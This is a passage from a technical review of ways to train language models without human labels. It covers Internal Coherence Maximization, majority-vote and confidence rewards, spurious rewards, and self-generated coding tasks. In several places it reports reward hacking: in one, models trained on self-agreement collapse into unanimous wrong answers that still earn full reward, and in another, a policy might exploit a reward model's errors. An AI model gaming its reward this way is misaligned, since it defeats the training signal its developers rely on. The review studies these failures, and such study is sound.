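where $c$ is 1 if two labels contradict each other and 0 otherwise. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the terms. Wen and colleagues start with 50 and sometimes reduce it to 20 or 30.

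One of their examples has four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must claims 3 and 4. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model assigns each of the four labels the same probability given the other three. This table uses invented probabilities to show the arithmetic.

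| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label | $\mathcal{P}(D)$ | $\mathcal{I}(D)$ | $U(D)$ with $\alpha=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

For the top row, $\mathcal{P}(D)=4\ln 0.9\approx-0.42$, and multiplying by 50 gives −21.1. The labels below it are exactly reversed, so lying and hacking count as harmless. These labels are equally free of contradictions and score lower only because the model has learned from human text what people mean by "harmless". Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of telling a preference from its opposite therefore arises here too, and pretraining resolves it.

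In the bottom row, every claim is labelled True. These labels make no sense, but they are very easy to predict, and they get the best score of the four despite their conflicts. (The two contradictory pairs count as four conflicts because the formula counts each pair in both orders.) The sensible labels would get the best score only if $\alpha$ were below about 18.5. Wen and colleagues likewise found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their search removes contradictions before it computes the score.

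### The search

Even 256 claims have $2^{256}$ possible sets of labels, far too many to try. ICM starts with about eight random labels, corrects any conflicts among them, and then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a claim, usually one that has a logical link to a claim with a label. It may already have a label, so the search can correct earlier mistakes.
2. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
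3. If this creates a conflict, try the consistent labels for the two claims and keep the combination with the best score.
4. Accept the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ changes by a negative amount $\Delta$, accept it anyway with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.

The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search continues. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step, but only about a 2% chance by the thousandth. The search can therefore abandon a poor set of labels early on, even if the score must fall before it rises. In a test where all the starting labels were wrong, final accuracy dropped only moderately.

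### Tests against human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM with Llama models on four tasks: judging whether answers to questions that invite common misconceptions are true (TruthfulQA), whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct (GSM8K-verification), which of two replies is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca), and which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table gives accuracy after training or prompting the model with labels from different sources.

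| Task | Benchmark or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| GSM8K-verification | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

On the gender task, five human annotators were right about 60% of the time on a sample of 100 pairs, so their labels would have been a poor guide for a model that could reach 80%. This is good evidence that a machine can label some things better than people can, but the correct labels on this task are determined by the authors' own reports of their gender, not by anyone's judgement.

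The Alpaca result is closer to the problem of rewarding helpful behaviour. The human training labels came from one annotator per pair, while the test labels were the majority verdict of four. ICM's advantage may mean that the pretrained model predicted the majority view better than a model trained on single opinions did.

Wen and colleagues found that training on ICM's labels, whose errors are not random, gave higher accuracy than training on labels with the same number of random errors. They suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's own understanding better. This helped on these tests, but a policy trained against such a reward model might learn to exploit its consistent mistakes.

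### Replication and simpler methods

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried to reproduce ICM with its official code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the gender task, it reached about 65% and then fell to 60%. The original ICM researchers confirmed that the settings matched theirs. Stopping at the peak would have given good labels, but finding the peak requires measuring accuracy against human labels, which are the kind of grounding ICM is supposed to avoid.

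They also found that much simpler methods work nearly as well. On Alpaca, showing the model a single example with a random label brought it within one point of its accuracy with correctly labelled examples. On Alpaca and GSM8K, training on the model's own first guesses, with contradictions removed, worked almost as well as training on the correct labels. This makes ICM's elaborate search look less important, but it supports the elicitation view, since even crude methods could draw out knowledge already in the pretrained models.

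With over ten times as many examples, reward models trained on correct labels became about 10 points more accurate. Most of the simple methods did not improve, and some fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this scale, partly because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of examples.

The answer key may also have contributed to the TruthfulQA result. Each question comes with several answers, and according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule requires two answers to have the same label exactly when they have the same verdict in the key. Although this looks like a rule of logic, it would supply human knowledge about which answers share a label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that isn't a national capital. If the model is given several wrong answers and told that they must be all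 true or all false, it needs to recognise only one as wrong to label them all correctly.

*Unsupervised Model Improvement via Internal Coherence Maximization* (2025), a community article on the Hugging Face website, reports that a separate implementation of ICM, combined with DPO, outperformed human-supervised methods. This result deserves less weight than the failed attempt with the original code, whose settings the original researchers had checked.

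### An assistant trained without human preference labels

In the most ambitious test of ICM, Wen and colleagues gave the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet model 5,000 unlabelled pairs of outputs and one description of the task, "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". The model labelled the pairs, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those labels to make a reward model. They made a second reward model from human labels that Anthropic had produced for commercial training. They then used each reward model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning over 250,000 episodes of mathematics, coding and instruction following.

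The long outputs required a modified version of ICM. The pretrained model first predicts a label for every pair. The system then divides the pairs into groups, fine-tunes a copy of the model on all the groups but one, and uses that copy to relabel the remaining group. It repeats this for every group, over several rounds. When labels conflict, the system keeps the one with the highest confidence and changes the others to match it.

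The two assistants did equally well on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. It also learned faster, 2.5 times as fast on chat. This experiment comes close to the clean test missing from the previous section, because the judge began as a pretrained model without post-training and no human labels were used to select among its verdicts.

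However, the scores came from another reward model, the one Anthropic used in production for Claude 4 Opus, and Wen and colleagues do not say what data it was trained on. If it was trained on human preferences, as production reward models usually are, the scores would be fairly strong evidence, because the assistant was trained against a different reward model. If the production model shared pretraining data or machine-made labels with the ICM reward model, the two might also share biases, and the scores would be partly circular. A blind comparison by people would have helped settle this.

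ICM did less well when the reward models were tested directly. On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known preferences, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on ICM labels was right 79% of the time, and the one trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average. The gap was clearest on difficult chat comparisons and on mathematics, where most of the reward models scored close to chance and the one trained on human labels reached 66%.

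Human labels lost their advantage when there were only 512 of them. ICM with 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat them by 6% with Claude 4 Sonnet and by 15.2% with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku. A developer with a small labelling budget might therefore do better with machine-made labels, even if a large set of careful human labels is still the best choice for a strong model.

### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM could not do. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and always labelled that poem as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the model had no existing tendency to rate poems that mention the sun more highly.

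The failure is unsurprising, since nobody could guess this preference from the instruction. But it shows that ICM recovers the meaning a phrase has in the pretrained model, which may not be what a particular user means. If most writing about feedback recommends tact, a user who prefers blunt criticism would probably get a reward model that favors tact. The labels might still predict one another very well, so a high score would not reveal the mismatch.

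A user with an unusual preference can often solve this problem by describing the preference. If the instruction had said that poems about the sun are better, the task would have been trivial. Preferences are harder to handle when people recognise them in examples but can't put them into words. A model may then learn more from a few dozen labelled examples than from any description.

Disagreement between groups is a related problem. ICM searches for labels that express one coherent concept, so if two communities disagree about which jokes are harmless, it isn't designed to represent both views. It would presumably settle on whichever view the pretrained model can predict more easily. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, which applies ICM to three sets of moral questions, notes that the variety of moral frameworks makes it hard to write correct answers for moral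 tests. That variety also makes it hard to say which framework a method should elicit.

### Concepts the model has but does not use

A method can also fail when the model has learned the right concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested unsupervised methods on political statements that varied both in accuracy and in whether they leaned left or right. The prompt asked the model to judge one or the other. Most of the methods did well on political leaning and badly on accuracy. They sorted the statements by leaning in both cases, because that difference was more prominent to the model.

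This problem is more serious than the one with the sun poems because the instruction here was clear. A developer who asked for a reward for truthfulness could get a reward for political agreement instead. Canavan and colleagues tested a method that takes less compute instead of ICM. In it, the model's labels from one round serve as examples for the next, and earlier work had found it about as accurate as ICM. Requiring labels to predict one another seems unlikely to solve the problem, because labels based on politics also predict one another.

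They also tested two conditions that most benchmarks leave out. In one, nearly all the training examples had the same correct label, as when only one computer script in a hundred is malicious. In the other, the data mixed mathematics with political value judgements that have no correct answer, and a good method would have been confident only about the mathematics. No method did reliably well in either condition. Combining several unsupervised predictors helped somewhat, as did adding labelled examples from an easier task, but neither was dependable.

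### What people still supply

ICM removes human labels from the reward, but several other human inputs remain:

- People write the task description, which tells the model what to look for. In the Claude experiment it named three qualities, and a different set would have produced a different assistant.
- People choose the consistency rule. On Alpaca, ICM almost always gave every claim the same label when the researchers removed the rule that A and B can't each be better than the other. On TruthfulQA, removing the rule made only a moderate difference.
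- People prepare the prompts and the examples. The original prompts ended with a stray space, and Shrivastava and colleagues found that deleting it improved the model's answers. The examples also have to contain a reasonable mix of correct and incorrect claims, which is hard to ensure without labels.
- People wrote most of the pretraining text. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) calls methods like ICM unsupervised in themselves but semi-supervised as part of the whole training process.

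None of these inputs is a human label or a human-written score that selects among candidate rewards, so the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model appears to meet the intermediate reading of "without human-curated grounding". The TruthfulQA experiment does not meet it if the consistency rule used the answer key.

Wen and colleagues expect people to stay involved in practice, by writing the principles that an assistant should follow and checking that the model interprets them as intended. Such a check could take little work. If a user judged 30 pairs, labels that were 80% accurate would match 24 of the user's verdicts on average. Labels unrelated to the user's preferences, as in the sun experiment, would match at least that many less than once in a thousand tries. But a user who discarded the labels that failed this check and tried again would be acting as a curator.

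## Rewards from the model's own confidence and agreement

Internal Coherence Maximization searches for labels and then trains a reward model on them. An intrinsic reward skips both steps. A program computes it during training from the policy's own answers or probabilities, without a judge, rubric or labels. People usually still supply the problems, and the main experiments use mathematics or science questions with short answers.

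### Agreement among answers

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, reward a model for agreeing with itself. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the questions of a test without seeing the answers. It writes 64 solutions to each question. A program extracts the final answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$, finds the most common one, and gives the reward

$$r(a_i)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i \text{ is the most common answer,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

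The table shows how often a single answer was right before and after training. AIME 2024 is a hard high-school competition, and MATH-500 is a broader set of competition problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8% → 0% | 40.8% → 51.0% |
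| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 51.7% → 69.2% | 89.6% → 90.9% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored almost as high on MATH-500 as when it trained on the correct answers. Gains were smaller on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, although this model's score fell there, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

Zuo and colleagues point out that training on majority votes can work even though the votes are often wrong on hard problems, because a wrong label can still produce correct rewards. Suppose the right answer is 7, and ten attempts give 4 three times, 7 once, and six other wrong answers once each. The most common answer, 4, becomes the label. The three 4s wrongly get a reward of 1 and the 7 wrongly gets 0, but the other six answers correctly get 0, so six of the ten rewards are correct. On AIME 2024, the majority votes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right on only 37% of problems at the start of training, but 92% of its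 rewards were correct.

That 92% is only about five points higher than the accuracy of giving every answer a reward of 0. The model was right 12.9% of the time before training, so all-zero rewards would have been about 87% correct, but they would have taught it nothing. In the example with ten attempts, the only answer that training makes more likely is wrong.

Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, and two good condolence letters will rarely match word for word. Some variants group answers by meaning instead, but the most common kind of letter isn't necessarily the best.

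### Confidence in each token

Other intrinsic rewards measure how sure the model is as it writes. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position $t$ it gives a probability distribution $\pi_t$ over its vocabulary $V$. The entropy $H(\pi_t)$ is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and low when one token dominates. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the entropy reward is

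$$r_{\text{entropy}}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(\pi_t),\qquad H(\pi_t)=-\sum_{v\in V}\pi_t(v)\ln\pi_t(v).$$

Self-certainty measures how far each distribution is from the uniform distribution $U$, in which every token is equally likely:

$$r_{\text{certainty}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\text{KL}}(U\,\|\,\pi_t),\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(U\,\|\,\pi_t)=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\ln\frac{1/|V|}{\pi_t(v)}.$$

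If a model with a vocabulary of four tokens gives each a probability of 25%, the entropy reward for that position is $-\ln 4\approx-1.39$ and self-certainty is 0. If it gives one token 97% and the others 1% each, the rewards rise to about −0.17 and 2.08. Neither reward depends on whether the favoured token is correct, so they favour correct answers only if the model is more confident when it is right.

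### Models that set their own problems

Some systems also do without human-written problems. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes R-Zero, in which one model proposes problems and another solves them. The solver gets reward for answers that match the majority vote of its attempts. The proposer gets the most reward for problems on which the solver's confidence is near 50%, and it loses reward for repeating itself. A problem on which nine of ten attempts agree is probably too easy to teach the solver much, while agreement among only five suggests a problem the solver can partly do and still learn from.

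The solver's majority answer is presumably less reliable on such problems than on easy ones. The proposer's reward therefore pushes training towards labels that are more likely to be wrong, and the new problems have no answer key to check them against. Yang and colleagues list drift in the feedback and collapse of the curriculum among the risks of this kind of training.

### Why these rewards sharpen

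He and colleagues argue that intrinsic rewards all work by sharpening the model's existing preferences. Their analysis starts from a standard form of reinforcement learning that rewards the policy but penalises it for moving away from its previous version. If the reward stays fixed, the best new policy is

$$\pi'(a)\propto\pi(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a majority-vote reward and $\beta=1$, the update multiplies the probability of the majority answer by $e\approx2.72$, leaves the others alone, and then rescales everything to add up to 100%.

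Suppose the model answers a problem correctly 35% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and gives other answers the remaining 20%. The wrong answer's weight becomes $0.45\times2.72\approx1.22$, and the total weight is $1.22+0.35+0.20\approx1.77$. The right answer's share falls from 35% to $0.35/1.77\approx20\%$. Repeating the update gives the following:

| | Start | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
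|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 35% | 20% | 9% | 4% |
| Wrong majority answer | 45% | 69% | 86% | 94% |
| Other answers | 20% | 11% | 5% | 2% |

If the 45% answer is instead the right one, the model's accuracy rises from 45% to 69%, 86% and 94%, by the same arithmetic. The average reward is the majority answer's share, so it follows the same path in both cases. You therefore can't tell from the reward alone whether the model is becoming more or less accurate.

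He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's share approaches 100% at a geometric rate if the majority answer never changes and every update makes some progress. Real training takes only a partial step each time, but when they trained on four problems separately, with 1,024 attempts per step, the majority answer's share moved in the predicted direction. On one problem, the leading answer started with far less than half of the votes, but its share rose from 12.7% to 39.4% in ten steps and 99.8% in fifty.

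The proof covers only majority voting. The paper sketches a proof for most of the other rewards and says that self-certainty needs a separate analysis. Its claim that all intrinsic methods sharpen the initial distribution therefore rests partly on empirical evidence.

TTRL also did better than this theory seems to allow. He and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 68.1% with single answers after training, compared with 50.8% for the original model's majority vote over 1,024 attempts. (Their table lists the test as AIME 2024, but the trained scores match those Zuo and colleagues report for AMC, an easier competition.) If training had only made the model more likely to give its original majority answer to each problem, accuracy could not have passed 50.8%. On at least 17% of the problems, the model must have moved towards a right answer that had lost the original vote.

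The likely reason is that training on one problem changes the answers to others. He et al. trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on single problems with a confidence reward. In 22 of 25 cases, training did not change whether the model's preferred answer was correct. But in a second experiment, they trained the model on each of six problems where the highest-reward attempt was mostly wrong, and it began to answer two other problems correctly. Those two were favourable test cases, because they were the ones that had gone from wrong to right in the first experiment.

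### Rise and collapse

In longer training, accuracy first rises and then falls. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with the majority-vote reward. At first, the model matched or beat a copy trained on the correct answers. Later, its answers to each problem agreed more and more, while its accuracy on three competitions dropped. This is reward hacking, because unanimous answers earn the full reward whether or not they are right.

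Other rewards failed in their own ways:

- **Probability of the whole answer.** This reward multiplies the token probabilities, so it favours short answers. Ten tokens at 90% each give 0.35, while a hundred give 0.00003. The model's answers became too brief.
- **Entropy.** The reward is an average over tokens, and repeated text is very predictable. The model padded its answers with repetition.
- **Self-certainty.** This degraded slowly, like majority voting. In some settings it did not collapse, but it also improved little.

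Tuning the training settings delayed collapse but didn't prevent it. With majority voting, the model collapsed within 20 steps under the worst setting and at around 1,000 under the best. Using more attempts per problem made collapse come sooner. With 32 attempts, the model collapsed within 180 steps, while with eight it lasted for a full pass through the data. Extra attempts make the vote a more accurate measure of the model's most likely answer, but they also train the model more strongly towards that answer.

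The starting model clearly affects when training collapses. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200, while a related Qwen model, already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, stayed stable throughout the run. He et al. conclude that the starting model determines the timing and engineering choices do not. That is too strong, because changing the settings also shifted the collapse considerably.

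This suggested a way to test a starting model. He et al. define reward accuracy as the share of rewards that match what the correct answers would have given, and the "model collapse step" as the point where it falls below 1%. Accuracy falls that low only when the model agrees with itself on wrong answers to almost every problem. Across seven models, the collapse step ranged from 14 to 195 under deliberately harsh settings. Models that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary training with correct answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training.

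The paper describes the collapse step as needing no correct answers, but computing reward accuracy, as the paper defines it, requires them. Agreement alone would be a poor substitute, because the answers of a model trained on only 32 problems also became nearly unanimous without the model collapsing. As with Internal Coherence Maximization, a developer who wants to stop at the peak needs some known answers, and that small answer key would then provide the curation.

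He and colleagues trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps. Training stayed stable with 128 or fewer problems and collapsed with 512 or more. They suggest that a small set teaches the model isolated answers without changing its general behaviour. They also found that the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from the original as the one trained on 32, which supports this explanation. But that seems a modest difference to explain why one collapsed and the other stayed stable.

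### How problems drag one another down

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers another explanation. All problems share the same network, although the sharpening theory treats each one separately. Some changes to the network, such as a preference for short answers or for a particular number, move every answer in the same direction. If such a change grows faster than the model settles on answers to individual problems, the model ends up giving the same answer to every problem.

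In Ding's simplified model there are $N$ problems, each with two possible answers, plus and minus. The log-odds of plus on problem $i$ are

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v.$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only problem $i$, $v$ affects all of them, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the coupling. When three attempts vote, the average push on a problem whose probability of plus is $p$ is

$$F=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

Suppose half the problems have $p=60\%$ and half have $p=40\%$. The pushes are about $+0.05$ and $-0.05$, so they cancel in the shared parameter. If chance then shifts the probabilities slightly towards plus, to 65% and 45%, the pushes become about $+0.07$ and $-0.02$, and the shared parameter moves further towards plus. If the probabilities instead start at 90% and 10%, a similar shift to 92% and 12% makes the pushes about $+0.06$ and $-0.08$, which moves the shared parameter back. The effect of a small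 shift changes from growing to shrinking when the starting probabilities pass 79% and 21%.

Collapse therefore depends on a race. Each problem gets only $1/N$ of the training, so with more problems the model takes longer to become confident about any one of them. The shared parameter receives updates from every problem and doesn't slow down. Ding derives a critical number of problems,

$$N_c\approx\frac{\Lambda_c}{\lambda^2\ln(F^{*}/F_0)},$$

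where $F_0$ is the size of the push at the start, $F^{*}\approx0.096$ is the largest possible push, and $\Lambda_c$ is the amount of amplification needed for collapse, about 2.6 in simulations. With $\lambda=0.1$ and problems that start at 62% confidence, $F_0\approx0.058$ and the formula gives roughly 510 problems. The simulated threshold was 536.

The theory makes four predictions, and Ding tested each by simulation:

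1. Collapse begins at a sharp threshold. Its probability went from 0 to 1 as the number of problems rose three- or fourfold.
2. Doubling the coupling should cut the critical number to about a quarter. The measured effect was slightly stronger, as a correction to the theory predicts.
3. Batch size, the number of problems in each update, should matter little. Raising it sixteenfold only moved the threshold from 355 to 765 problems.
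4. Models that start out confident should never collapse. None did, even with much longer training.

The simulations follow Ding's own equations with random sampling added, so they test the mathematics more than the claim about real networks. To test that claim, Ding trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. A version designed to cancel any push shared by all inputs never collapsed until Ding restored a shared push. In the ordinary version, collapse became more common with more problems and with a less confident starting network. These results are good evidence that coupling can cause collapse.

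Collapse was harder to predict in advance. Estimates made from the network before reward training were on the correct side of 50% in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network with an estimated risk near zero collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so it is still unknown whether coupling explains the threshold between 128 and 512 problems.

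A proposed remedy adds a reward for keeping the two answers balanced across each batch. In the Transformer, this stopped the network from giving the same answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network had learned to give confident, balanced answers that were unrelated to the sums.

### Gains from random rewards

Early gains are weaker evidence for an intrinsic reward than they appear. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards that carry little or no information about the right answer. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by the following amounts.

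| Reward for | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The majority answer | 27.1 |
| A known wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

The majority vote beat the coin toss by less than 6 points, so most of its gain on this model may have nothing to do with the votes being right. This model and this test are also among those used in TTRL's most striking results.

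The effect depends heavily on the model. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Qwen's gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. However, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic task, but not on the others tested.

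The review describes three competing explanations for how random rewards can improve a model's mathematics. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can raise a token's probability. With a common limit of 1.2 times the old value, a token at 10% can rise only to 12%, while a token at 90% can't reach its limit of 108%. Random updates can therefore favour behaviours that are already common. Shao and colleagues found one such behaviour in Qwen2.5-Math, which often writes program code as part of its reasoning without running it. Random and other spurious rewards increased how often it did this from 65% to over 90%.

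The second explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards lead the model to recall stored answers instead of reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that contamination explains its own results, because its training data do not appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. The third explanation is that stronger models benefit whatever the reward, and its supporters argue that the effect of clipping is too small to matter.

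Changing the prompt had a similar effect without any training. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post about the same work, an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's result on MATH-500 by 19.4%.

These findings don't explain all of TTRL's gains. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 15 points on MATH-500 and Mistral-Nemo gained 10, and random rewards often fail to help Llama models. But the comparison is loose because the experiments used different model versions and settings. A random-reward control on each of Zuo and colleagues' models would have shown how much the votes contributed.

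### What sharpening is good for

Defenders can accept most of this and still find sharpening useful. If a model solves a problem in 45% of its attempts and no other answer is as common, a user could find the correct answer by sampling many answers and taking a vote each time. Sharpening trains the model to give the winning answer directly, so one attempt is usually enough.

Test-time training suits this purpose because the set of problems is small. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 40 competition problems, and accuracy rose and stayed up both on those problems and on a separate competition. They also trained on 32 problems chosen because almost every majority vote was wrong. The model still improved on other tests, although after 100 steps none of its majority votes on the training problems was correct.

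This result is reassuring about safety, but it raises doubts about what the reward contributes. If a model improves while nearly every label is wrong, the labels cannot have taught it the right answers. The gain probably comes from something more general, such as finishing answers in the expected format or relying on a way of reasoning the model already knew.

That is roughly what the elicitation view would predict. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to find out how much skill a model has before it gets feedback about correctness. In one test, the researchers replaced the problems with random tokens. The results of training an OLMo-2 model differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The prompt seems to bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random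 updates then reinforce.

An intrinsic reward can thus be useful for raising an outside score through training. But so can a reward assigned by coin toss, so a higher score does not show that the reward distinguishes good answers from bad ones, which is what matters for the curator argument.

Researchers have proposed several ways to improve majority voting. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that majority voting discards all information about the less common answers, some of which may be right. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only under strict conditions and labels some answers as wrong.

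In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish errors due to chance, which arise because a few attempts may not reflect how likely the model is to give each answer, from errors due to bias, which arise when the model's most probable answer is wrong. Their method makes smaller updates when a vote looks unreliable. It matched or beat the strongest alternative in 24 of 30 settings, but it addresses only the effects of chance. They say the bias is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision.

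*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets supervision from a tool that checks popular answers before they can gain more votes, and He and colleagues expect rewards based on checking to scale further than rewards based on confidence.

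## Rewards from running code, checking proofs and predicting text

An intrinsic reward is the same for a confident right answer and a confident wrong one. When the question is what a program prints, running the program in a Python interpreter shows which answer is right. Rewards from checks like this depend on something outside the model, but nobody has to rate the model's answers.

### Easy to check, hard to solve

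One arithmetic puzzle is to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, using each once and any of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The solution is $8\div(3-8\div3)$. Checking it takes a few seconds: $8\div3$ is $2\tfrac{2}{3}$, subtracting that from 3 leaves $\tfrac{1}{3}$, and 8 divided by $\tfrac{1}{3}$ is 24. Finding it can take much longer, because there are 1,920 ways to arrange the numbers, operations and brackets.

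Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it by what a model gains from filtering its answers. A generator $f$ writes many answers, a verifier $g$ scores them with $\hat u_g$, and a rule $w$ turns the scores into weights, for instance by keeping high-scoring answers and discarding the rest. If $J$ is the average true quality of the answers, then

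$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big)-J(f).$$

Suppose a model solves 40% of problems and then verifies its own answers, accepting 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 32 right and 18 wrong, so 64% of the kept answers are right, a gap of 24 points over the original 40%. The gap would be zero if the model accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate.

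Song and colleagues measured the gap in models without post-training, using 128 answers to each of several thousand math problems. Small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B had no gap with nearly every checking method, although they could solve some of the problems. The gap was positive in larger models that reasoned before giving a score and, as a share of the possible improvement, grew steadily with the computing power used in pretraining. But when a model trained repeatedly on its own filtered answers, the gap shrank to about zero within a few rounds, in both large and small models, and the answers became less varied.

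Most models also had no useful gap on tasks that depend on looking up facts. This seems to conflict with *The Future of Facts*, in which Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. Every model learned to recognise the right answer before it could produce it. The two results may be compatible, because Davidson and colleagues mostly asked about wrong answers that the models had not produced themselves. A model's own wrong answers are probably harder for it to reject, because it already rates them as plausible.

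A verifier for facts can also go out of date. When Davidson and colleagues changed an invented fact and trained models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Reinforcement learning from their verdicts would have rewarded obsolete answers.

### How Absolute Zero makes its own problems

*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a system that needs no collection of problems and no answer key. One language model both sets programming tasks and solves them, and Python does the checking:

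1. The model sees a few earlier tasks and proposes a different one, consisting of a short program and an input.
2. Python runs the program. The system discards the task if the program crashes, uses certain risky packages, or gives different outputs on two runs.
3. The output becomes part of the answer key, and the system hides one part of the task from the solver.
4. The same model tries several times to supply the hidden part, and earns 1 for each success.
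5. The model also earns a reward for having set the task, based on how often the attempts succeeded.
6. Both rewards update the model, and the task joins the collection from which later examples come.

Suppose the program reverses a word and removes its vowels, and the input is "reward". Python returns "drwr". In a deduction task, the solver sees the program and "reward" and has to predict "drwr". In an abduction task, it sees the program and "drwr" and has to find an input that produces it. Both "reward" and "rwrd" would earn the point, because Python runs the program on the proposed input and checks the output. In an induction task, the solver sees a description and half of a set of input-output pairs, and has to write a program that also works on the other half.

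If $\bar r$ is the solver's success rate, the reward for setting the task is

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A task the solver gets right in seven of eight attempts receives a reward of 0.125, and one it gets right only once receives 0.875. The formula therefore gives the highest rewards to tasks the solver can barely do, although the paper describes it as favouring moderate difficulty. Labels from running the program are as reliable for hard tasks as for easy ones, unlike labels from a majority vote.

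Running a program twice won't always reveal that its output is random, however. A program that outputs the result of a coin toss gives the same output twice half the time.

The table shows average scores on tests of coding and mathematics that people had written.

| Starting model | Coding, before → after | Mathematics, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
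| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

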